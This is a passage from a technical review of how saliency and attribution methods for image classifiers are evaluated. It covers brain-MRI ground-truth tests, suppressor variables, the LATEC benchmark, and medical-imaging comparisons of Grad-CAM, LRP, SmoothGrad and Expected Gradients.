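| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Brain stem volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

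When the researchers blanked out the region, prediction collapsed for nine of the ten targets. For the brain stem, the network could still recover a good part of the answer from the rest of the scan. How precisely the test locates the other nine signals depends on how much tissue the researchers removed, and they give the margin around the blanked region as 20 millimetres in one place and 2 in another. If the larger figure is correct, the collapse shows only that the signal lies in or near the region.

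### Four stages and three scores

The ten single-region tasks form the first of four stages, which become more realistic but have less certain answers:

- **Single regions.** The correct map highlights the region behind the corrected measurement.
- **Artificial diseases.** A person counts as a patient if one corrected measurement is high and another is low, such as a large gyrus rectus area with a small caudate. The correct map highlights both regions.
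- **White-matter lesions.** The network predicts the total volume of a person's white-matter hyperintensities, bright spots associated with stroke and dementia. The answer key is a separate lesion mask for each person.
- **Brain age.** The network predicts a person's age. The researchers compare the 17 highest-ranked regions in the map with 17 regions that a meta-analysis links to ageing.

The networks did less well on the artificial diseases than their accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80 suggest, because labelling everyone healthy would be right about 75 per cent of the time. In the lesion task, the network did not have to rely only on the lesions, although its R² of 0.93 suggests that it mostly did. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the brain-age comparison measures plausibility. Picking 17 of the 101 regions at random would give about 3 matches.

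Their main score is relevance mass accuracy, the share of relevance inside the correct region. For single regions, they added two more scores. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target is among the three highest-ranked brain regions, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time by chance. The false positive rate is how often a map has strong relevance more than 2 centimetres from the target. Relevance counts as strong if it is above the 99th percentile of the values within 2 centimetres of the target.

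### Grad-CAM and LRP failed in different ways

The researchers applied the methods to a 3D version of ResNet-50. The table shows results for eight single-region targets, excluding the brain stem and ventricles. The LRP column gives the lowest and highest rates among four standard sets of rules.

| Target | True positives: Grad-CAM | True positives: SmoothGrad | False positives: LRP | False positives: SmoothGrad |
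|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
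| Gyrus rectus area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM found four of the eight regions in most people and almost never found the other four. Siegel and colleagues write that it failed consistently, but "erratically" would be more accurate. Someone who tested it only on the caudate might have concluded that it worked.

LRP's errors were worst on the two thickness measurements, which are also the ones with many correlated voxels far from the target. These distant correlations can't explain all of its errors, because LRP also highlighted distant regions in 29 to 59 per cent of cases for the caudate, where 99 per cent of the correlated voxels were in or near the caudate itself.

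Averaged over tasks, SmoothGrad also had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. The general pattern was the same on a second network design, a 3D DenseNet-121. DeepLIFT and gradient times input also did well. The study did not include LIME.

The choice of method can change a medical conclusion. Brain-age networks tend to overestimate the age of people with multiple sclerosis, whose ventricles are often enlarged. Siegel and colleagues compared maps for 142 patients against those for similar healthy people. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the network relied more on the area around the ventricles in patients, which would suggest that it treated the damage as ageing. According to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, it relied on this area less, which would suggest that it had learned to discount the disease. The single-region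 tests favour the second group of methods, but nobody knows which group is right about this network.

### Suppressor variables: useful but unrelated to the target

The corrected measurements create a new problem, because a network can't predict them well from the hippocampus alone. Suppose two people have identical hippocampi of 4.0 cubic centimetres, but the volumes predicted from the rest of their brains are 3.7 and 4.2. Their corrected values are 0.3 and −0.2, and a network needs information from elsewhere in the brain to tell them apart.

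The brain-wide patterns are then suppressor variables, features that improve a prediction without being statistically related to the target. Here they are unrelated to the target because what is left over after a linear regression is uncorrelated with the variables used in it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the marker that reveals it differs between them. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately.

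*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has the simplest version of the calculation. If $s$ is the disease signal and $d$ the sex-specific level, the inputs and the best prediction are

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

For a patient with $s = 3$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 5 and 2. They contribute 5 and −2 to the output of 3, measured from a baseline of zero. An explanation method that reports these numbers is faithful, because the model uses $x_2$, and setting it to zero would raise the output to 5. But a doctor who saw that sex mattered to the model might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

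Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Most of the methods they tested, including LIME and LRP, could not separate such features from suppressors. For linear models, they describe an alternative score, the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, if $s$ and $d$ are independent, this gives

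$$\text{Cov}(x_1, \hat{s}) = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, \hat{s}) = 0$$

so sex drops out. That suits a researcher who wants to learn about the disease. It is less useful for someone checking the model, who needs to know that a wrong entry for the patient's sex would change the diagnosis.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that methods which highlight suppressors cannot be used to answer questions about confounding, because they don't distinguish a feature that is related to the target from one that only helps remove noise from another feature. For example, a radiologist who sees a highlighted chest tube would still not know whether the network uses the tube as a sign of disease or only corrects for its presence in the image.

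All this weakens the claim by Siegel and colleagues that any relevance outside the target is a failure of the method. They concede in their supplementary material that some of it could reflect suppressors, and argue that medical explanations should prioritize regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable standard for a useful map, but a map can be faithful without meeting it.

However, suppressors probably don't explain most of LRP's errors. Gradient times input would also highlight them, yet it did well on the same tasks. Training networks on scans that show only the target region could measure the suppressors' influence. If R² stayed the same, the rest of the brain would be irrelevant to the prediction and the answer key would be correct.

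### Why LRP and Grad-CAM might fail on brain scans

Gradient times input is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule, so its success suggests that the modified rules cause LRP's poor results. Researchers chose the modified rules partly because they produce clean outlines of objects in photographs. Siegel and colleagues suggest three ways these rules could fail on brain scans.

The first is a bias towards sharp edges. The strongest contrasts in a brain scan are at the borders of the ventricles and the brain stem, whatever the network is predicting, while structures below the cortex often fade into their surroundings.

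The second is that the rules discard or play down negative evidence. This may do little harm on photographs, but when a network predicts a volume, signs that a structure is small are as informative as signs that it is large.

The third possibility is that extremely bright or dark voxels inflate the relevance passed back to them. The false positive rates give this some support. Two of the four rule sets differ from the other two only in the first layer, where they use a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly over the input voxels regardless of their values. The flat rule lowered the false positive rate in all 16 comparisons, for instance from 0.53 to 0.29 for the caudate. However, many errors remained, and the flat rule may have lowered the rate partly by smoothing the maps.

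One proposed explanation for Grad-CAM's poor performance is that it uses the last convolutional layer, which suits objects made of parts, whereas a white-matter lesion is a patch of unusually bright voxels. The layer's coarse grid also limits Grad-CAM. If the 3D network shrinks each dimension by a factor of 32, as a standard ResNet-50 does, each grid cell covers a cube about 3 centimetres wide, much larger than the pallidum.

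But using the finer, second-to-last layer group did not solve the problem. It raised Grad-CAM's true positive rate from 0.06 to 0.65 for the hippocampus, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.08 for the caudate. Coarseness also can't easily explain why Grad-CAM found the pallidum in 71 per cent of people and the putamen, which lies beside it, in none. Another possible cause is that Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of its weighted sum. If a network represents the putamen mainly through features that lower the network's output, the putamen would not appear on any map.

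Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to gradient times input, which uses zero as its baseline, because a voxel with zero intensity is not brain tissue and so makes a poor point of comparison. A zero baseline can't be why the other methods failed, since gradient times input did well despite using one. The objection may not apply here, because the researchers standardised the scans before training. That normally means subtracting the mean, so zero would represent average intensity, not black.

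### The ranking reverses on photographs

To test whether the kind of image was responsible, Siegel and colleagues ran the same implementations on ImageNet photographs, using the 2D counterpart of their network. They scored the maps by relevance mass accuracy against 7,769 outlines of the labelled objects. LRP and Grad-CAM now scored highly, and SmoothGrad comparatively poorly.

Their chart of this comparison shows the order of the methods but exaggerates small gaps. They rescaled the scores separately for each brain task and each category of photograph, so the best method in a row always gets 1 and the worst 0, even if their original scores were almost equal.

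They attribute the reversal to a "domain mismatch": LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs and fail on data with different properties. But the two halves of the experiment differ in more than the images:

| | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3D, one channel | 2D, three colour channels |
| Task | Mostly predicting a number | Choosing among 1,000 classes |
| Answer key | Mostly regions built to carry the signal | Outlines of labelled objects |
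| Negative values in the map | Made positive | Set to zero |
| Values kept | Highest 1 per cent | Highest 5 per cent |
| DeepLIFT baseline | Average scan | Zero |

SmoothGrad's low score on photographs may be partly due to how Siegel and colleagues handled negative values, which could have hurt this method in particular. Smilkov and colleagues and Hooker and colleagues both got better results on photographs when they removed the signs of the gradients. Siegel and colleagues kept the signs when they added up the three colour channels, so positive and negative values could cancel out, and then discarded any negative totals.

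The answer keys differ just as much. A method that tends to highlight sharp edges can score well against an object outline regardless of which features the network used. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found this tendency on photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images, so that networks could use it to tell the classes apart. For comparison, they trained other networks on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes, and others on images without it.

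Two versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients and two further methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the relevance assigned to that area, while the type of training explained at most 3 per cent. The highlighting may be correct, because the watermark affected the output even of networks that had never seen one, making them less accurate when it appeared mainly on dogs. But the experiment shows that LRP tends to highlight conspicuous structures in other images as well as brain scans. On ordinary photographs, scoring maps by how well they match an object's outline may favour LRP because of this tendency.

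However, LRP can also do well when the right answer is known, at least on synthetic scenes of sharp-edged shapes against a plain background. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, LRP came first even though outlining every shape would not earn a good score. It placed 72 per cent of its top-ranked pixels on the right object, compared with 53 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

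Other results don't fit a simple divide between photographs and other images. Grad-CAM had the best average score on satellite scenes, and SmoothGrad came last at locating abnormalities on limb X-rays. The evidence shows that a method's score on ImageNet objects is a poor guide to its score on these brain tasks, but not that the type of image causes the difference. A fairer test would use 2D slices of the same scans, a classification task, and identical processing for both kinds of image. The University of Tübingen is developing the framework further in *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a project that runs until the end of 2028.

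### Synthetic lesions

Artificial lesions let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and Ritter placed them on either computer-generated noise or slices of brain MRI. The maps varied strongly with the method, and also with the background. Similarly, the methods tested in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) scored lower when real photographs replaced a plain black background. These comparisons are better evidence than the ImageNet experiment that the surrounding image itself affects a method's results.

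The training images also matter. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added three to five bright lesions to each brain slice, either all round or all irregular. They took networks pre-trained on either ImageNet or brain slices and fine-tuned some or all of the layers to tell the two lesion types apart. Their score was equivalent to relevance rank accuracy, with the lesions as the mask.

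The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain slices gave better maps with every method. The gap was especially clear when most layers kept their original weights. A "domain mismatch" can therefore come partly from the network, even when the explanation method and the test images stay the same. The tests included LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, so they can't confirm the ranking on the UK Biobank scans. Map scores for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor, even though most networks were over 90 per cent accurate.

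Siegel and colleagues object that inserting lesions turns the task into detecting artificial patterns, which may not show how a method handles real anatomy. The objection is strong for tests that insert bright blobs with computer-generated shapes. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reduces the problem by using a generative model to draw more realistic lesions on healthy scans, while leaving every pixel outside the lesion mask unchanged. A network may still use pixels outside the mask, because healthy tissue around a lesion can act as a suppressor by showing what the scan would have looked like without the lesion.

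## One benchmark across photographs, retinal scans and satellite images

Grad-CAM had the best average score on satellite scenes and often missed the right region on brain scans, but these results come from separate studies with different networks, metrics and processing. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran the same methods and metrics on several kinds of image in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, and its image part covers ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and the RESISC45 satellite scenes.

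They conclude that rankings "typically generalize well" from one dataset to another. The results for individual datasets support this for the best and worst methods, but much less for those in between.

### How LATEC ranks the methods

The retinal scans are cross-sections of the eye made by optical coherence tomography (OCT) and fall into four classes. The satellite dataset, RESISC45, has 45 classes. For each dataset, Klein and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, and a vision transformer called DeiT. Each network correctly classified at least 99.7 per cent of the retinal test scans and 95 per cent of the satellite scenes.

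LATEC also includes 3D medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. In total it has 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric, of which 2,700 involve flat images. The metrics have no common scale, so the benchmark compares ranks:

1. For each combination, score the maps of 50 images and take the median.
2. Average these medians over the three datasets and three networks.
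3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Average each method's ranks over the 11 faithfulness metrics, the 6 robustness metrics and the 3 complexity metrics, and record how much the ranks vary.

Ranking stops a metric with very large values from dominating the average. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so two methods with almost equal scores can end up several places apart. LATEC has no random-map control, because Klein and colleagues aimed only to compare methods with each other. First place therefore doesn't show that a method beats a map of random numbers, which outscored most real methods on some metrics in the satellite study by Klotz and colleagues.

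### Do the metrics agree more than chance?

If a metric ranked $m$ methods at random, the variance of a method's rank would be

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{m^2-1}{12}$$

If the faithfulness metrics ranked the 14 methods that work on convolutional networks at random, the ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.0. The actual average on those networks was about 3.3, so the metrics agreed only a little more than random rankings would.

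Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check each method separately. For every dataset and network, they tested whether the metrics' ranks for a method varied significantly less than random ranks. The table gives the share of cases in which the ranks did.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
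| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Score-CAM | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

For the first four methods, the metrics agreed more than expected by chance in only about 27 per cent of cases, and the complexity metrics, which always agreed, raise that average. On faithfulness alone, Score-CAM passed in one case out of nine, which is about the rate expected from random ranks in a test at the 10 per cent level. However, the test uses only 11 ranks, so it can miss real agreement.

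Some of the disagreement comes from metrics that resemble a particular method. Occlusion ranked third on region perturbation, which replaces whole patches of the image, but 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which remove pixels in much finer steps. Occlusion scores whole patches, so it cannot order the pixels inside one. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods and 17 metrics for models that read documents, uses the same segments and baseline values in its metrics and explanations, which could favour methods that cover segments.

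Trying to fix a metric can also change its rankings. ROAD, a deletion metric, fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours so that the image looks less unnatural. Its rankings were negatively correlated with those of ordinary deletion, so a study's conclusions about the same maps could depend on which of the two it used.

### Expected Gradients came out ahead

The method that Klein and colleagues recommend as a starting point is Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that avoids choosing a single baseline image. It draws the baseline $x'$ at random from a set of real images, picks a random point $a$ between 0 and 1 on the path to the image being explained, and averages the result over many draws:

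$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,a}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Averaging attributions over baselines taken from other images helps when dark pixels are evidence. Suppose a linear model gives a black pixel a weight of −2, so that darkness raises the score. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel an attribution of −2 × (0 − 0) = 0. If the same pixel has values of 0.5 and 0.7 in two other images, using those images as baselines gives attributions of 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.2.

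The table shows average ranks on flat images, where lower is better. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many reference images.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
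| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

Expected Gradients was the most robust method and the second most faithful, behind DeepLIFT SHAP. Both average over many baselines, and each beat the single-baseline method it is built on, which is some evidence that using a fixed baseline value makes explanations worse. Still, the recommended method ranked only about sixth on average (5.9) across the faithfulness metrics.

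None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested Expected Gradients, but Mohan and Peeples had tested it under its other name, GradientSHAP. It had the best average rank on their multispectral satellite scenes.

Grad-CAM came ninth of 17 on faithfulness and joint third on robustness. Its faithfulness rank again varied by metric, from third on IROF to 12th on deletion.

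LIME came last on faithfulness and joint last on robustness, and Klein and colleagues advise against it for images. But they ran it with only 10 samples per image, compared with the usual 1,000, and divided the image into 16-pixel squares instead of superpixels. They also used lasso regression, which can give non-zero coefficients to at most as many regions as there are samples, so at least 186 of the 196 squares in a 224-pixel image got no credit. The result is a reason for caution about LIME with very few samples, but weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. The small number of samples may not fully explain the result, because LIME also used 10 samples on point clouds, with a different type of regression, and had the best average faithfulness rank there.

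SmoothGrad is not in the main ranking. Klein and colleagues added it to five of the leading methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. They did not rank SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients, so we cannot tell from LATEC whether SmoothGrad's strong results in the brain-scan study by Siegel and colleagues extend to other images.

### Does the order on photographs predict the order elsewhere?

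Klein and colleagues claim that the amount of disagreement among metrics hardly depends on the dataset. Their data clearly support this. For faithfulness, the average standard deviation of a method's ranks was 3.43 on photographs, 3.25 on retinal scans and 3.43 on satellite scenes.

That finding doesn't imply that the same methods rank highest across datasets. Reversing every ranking on the retinal scans would leave the standard deviations unchanged.

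The claim that the order of methods carries over needs separate evidence. The main ranking can't supply it, because it averages over datasets before ranking. An appendix gives the average faithfulness ranks for each dataset, rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Photographs | Retinal scans | Satellite scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 | 10 |
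| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| LRP | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| LIME | 13 | 14 | 13 |

Expected Gradients ranked first or tied for first on all three datasets. Grad-CAM averaged 8.0 overall, but it tied for first on photographs and ranked in the lower half on satellite scenes. Guided backpropagation did equally well on photographs and satellite scenes but was among the worst methods on retinal scans.

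The rank correlation for all 17 methods, calculated from these rounded ranks, is 0.46 between photographs and retinal scans and 0.64 between photographs and satellite scenes. Much of this correlation comes from LIME and its close relative Kernel SHAP, which did badly on all three image types. Without them, the correlations drop to 0.25 and 0.47. A method's rank on photographs is therefore a weak guide to its rank on retinal scans and a moderate guide to its rank on satellite scenes. Robustness ranks are slightly more consistent across image types, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.73 for all 17 methods.

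These figures may understate the true similarity, because random error weakens a correlation and most of the averages have a standard error of 1 to 2 ranks. The test setup also changed along with the images. Klein and colleagues tuned some metrics separately for each dataset, and the noise in the local Lipschitz estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1 on photographs and satellite scenes but 0.0002 on retinal scans. They also normalised the colours of the satellite scenes but apparently not those of the retinal scans, so the baseline value of zero probably meant an average colour in the satellite scenes and black in the retinal scans.

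LATEC's results seem to conflict less with the satellite study by Klotz and colleagues when only the five methods they tested are compared. Among those five, DeepLIFT ranks first for faithfulness on satellite scenes in LATEC, Grad-CAM and Occlusion tie for second, and LIME and LRP tie for last. Klotz and colleagues also found LIME and LRP the weakest on their faithfulness estimate. Grad-CAM led in their study partly because of which methods they left out.

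### What changes on a transformer

Each layer of a vision transformer computes attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on the others. Three more explanation methods use these weights. Raw attention displays the weights of the last layer, attention rollout combines the weights of all layers, and LRP attention uses relevance propagation to pick out attention that supports a particular class.

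The next table gives each method's final position on faithfulness, averaged over the three image datasets. Half positions are ties.

| Method | Convolutional networks (of 14) | Transformer (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| LRP attention | | 2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 |
| Attention rollout | | 4 |
| Raw attention | | 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 14 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 16.5 |
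| LIME | 14 | 16.5 |

Most methods ranked about the same on both kinds of network, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for the 14 methods tested on both. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are the clearest exceptions. On robustness, Grad-CAM fell from joint first to joint 12th. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of the two kinds of network represent images differently.

The researchers also had to adapt the methods to transformers. Keeping only positive values often left Grad-CAM's map empty, so they used absolute values instead. With LRP, the relevance no longer adds up to the class score on a transformer, and only one of the method's rules works. The drop in rank therefore applies to these adapted versions, and a better adaptation might do well.

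LRP attention's second place is uncertain too. It ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another, and its ranks had a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with the 4.9 expected from random ranks among 17 methods. Attention methods did well on robustness as a group, but raw attention, which does not depend on the class being explained, was more robust than the class-specific LRP attention. Ayyar and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two methods for transformers, so part of this robustness may come from not depending on the class.

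### Why the complexity metrics always agree

The complexity metrics in LATEC are the Gini index, entropy and a count of the pixels above a threshold. They nearly always produce the same ranking, but that doesn't show that they measure what people find simple. All three ignore where pixels lie, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves every score unchanged.

For example, a map that highlights 100 pixels equally and leaves the rest at zero has an entropy of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, whether the pixels form one square or are scattered across the image. An equally highlighted square of 50 by 50 pixels has an entropy of 7.8, so it counts as more complex under these metrics than the 100 scattered pixels.

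LRP came first on complexity because it concentrates on very few pixels, while Grad-CAM's smooth patches put it near the bottom. But when Klein and colleagues looked at the maps themselves, they found Grad-CAM's less noisy and better localised. They suspect the metrics work on the tiny images for which researchers first proposed them, and recommend developing new metrics or asking people directly.

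Even the entropy ranking differs between studies. On satellite scenes, Klotz and colleagues ranked Grad-CAM best and LRP worst of their five methods on entropy, whereas LATEC ranked LRP best and Grad-CAM worst of the same five. One possible reason is that LATEC discards negative attributions before scoring, which sets many pixels of a signed map to exactly zero.

### Head and neck cancer: a different order

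In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) applied LATEC's ranking approach to a single medical task. They trained a 3D DenseNet-121 on CT and PET scans of 488 patients to predict how soon the cancer would return or the patient would die, and tested it on another 163. They ranked 13 methods with 24 metrics, including six for plausibility, which LATEC leaves out.

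| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Ma and colleagues name Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT the best methods overall. Expected Gradients was again the most robust but ranked 12th of 13 on faithfulness.

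Part of this difference may come from using 3D scans rather than flat images. On LATEC's 3D medical scans, with convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients came first on faithfulness and DeepLIFT joint second, while Grad-CAM came last of 14. But the two studies' faithfulness rankings hardly agree beyond those leaders. Over the 13 methods that both studies tested, the rank correlation for faithfulness is about 0.14 with LATEC's 3D scans and about zero with its flat images. For robustness, it is about 0.3 with the 3D scans and 0.6 with the flat images.

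The faithfulness ranking in the cancer study is itself weak. For most methods, the ranks varied between metrics at least as much as random ranks would. The average rank across all 13 methods is 5.9, but it would be 7 without ties, which suggests that some metrics gave several methods the same score. The network was also a modest predictor, correctly picking which of two patients had the earlier recurrence or death about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

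The plausibility scores are also hard to interpret because the network's input was the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and a mask of the tumour. The mask is 1 inside the tumour and 0 outside, so it brightens every tumour voxel by a third of the full range. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by this brightness, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in effect also multiply by it if their baseline is zero. These three methods had the best plausibility ranks, but they may have matched the tumour mask partly because the mask was already in the input.

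### Eleven methods on photographs and ten medical datasets

A larger set of medical images appears in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods with six metrics on ImageNet and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised images. These are some of the average ranks on a ResNet-50:

| Images | Best method | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
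|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Guided backpropagation (3.8) | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Retinal OCT scans | SmoothGrad (2.0) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Blood cells | A variant of Integrated Gradients (2.7) | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Skin lesions | Occlusion (3.8) | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Tissue slides | Plain gradient (3.5) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Breast ultrasound | Occlusion (3.8) | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Grad-CAM ranked second on photographs but did not rank first on any of the ten medical datasets. The plain gradient was the worst method on photographs and the best on tissue slides. With a transformer, Grad-CAM tied for first on photographs, whereas its ranking fell in LATEC.

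For each dataset, these averages are based on less evidence than they appear to be. Two of the six metrics have identical values in every row, so the averages count one measurement twice. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 put nearly every image in the same class, which leaves little for a map to explain. Grad-CAM ranks second on photographs, but its average combines the best insertion score of all 11 methods with the worst deletion score.

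The retinal images allow a comparison between the two benchmarks, because MedMNIST's OCT set is a reduced version of the scans in LATEC. Five methods appear in both: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Occlusion. The plain gradient has the best average rank of the five according to Kowsar and colleagues and the worst faithfulness rank in LATEC. Their average includes a robustness metric, and LATEC's rank combines three networks, so the two ranks measure different things. Changing the protocol can evidently reorder the methods even when the kind of image stays the same.

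## One X-ray, several explanations: when methods disagree

The choice of explanation method can change which network looks most dependable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much each network's maps changed during training. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under one method, and DenseNet201 did under another.

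### Three networks, two kinds of map

DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 were pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained to sort X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Training updated only the last layer during the first ten passes through the data, then every layer during the next ten, the fine-tuning phase. Elangovan and Ting compared maps from the 8th and 19th passes, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so a corrected mistake can't explain a changed map. By the 19th pass, all three networks had an area under the ROC curve above 0.99.

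Both explanation methods are variants of Grad-CAM. If $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score for cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $A^k$, they compute

$$L^{\text{Layer}}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad L^{++}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM (left) gives every cell its own weight. Like Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (right) gives each feature map a single weight $w_k$, but calculates it as a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead of a plain average.

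To measure stability, Elangovan and Ting rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the area above 0.2, and calculated the overlap (IoU) between the areas from before and after fine-tuning.

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ can respond differently to the same change in gradients. Suppose a single feature map has two active cells, both with the value 1, and their gradients are 0.8 and 0.2. LayerCAM gives them 1 and 0.25 after rescaling, so both pass the threshold. If fine-tuning changes the gradients to 0.9 and 0.1, the second cell drops to 0.11 and disappears, and the overlap between the maps before and after fine-tuning is 0.5. Grad-CAM++ gives both cells the same value each time, so its overlap is 1. In other cases Grad-CAM++ can have the lower overlap, because a change in one cell's gradient alters the weight of the whole feature map.

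The table shows the results, along with the correlation between the full maps, which needs no threshold.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method, just as nobody should call a result statistically significant without naming the test. That seems right, but the reversal is smaller than it looks. Their averages give tuberculosis 53 per cent of the weight, although only 141 of the 3,354 test images show it. Weighting every image equally shrinks InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM from 0.078 to 0.019.

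Within each class, the more stable of the top two networks is mostly the same with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. DenseNet201 is more stable on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 is more stable on tuberculosis and lung opacity images. The order differs between the methods only for pneumonia. The overall ranking flips mainly because the gaps between the two networks change size. On COVID-19 images, for instance, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

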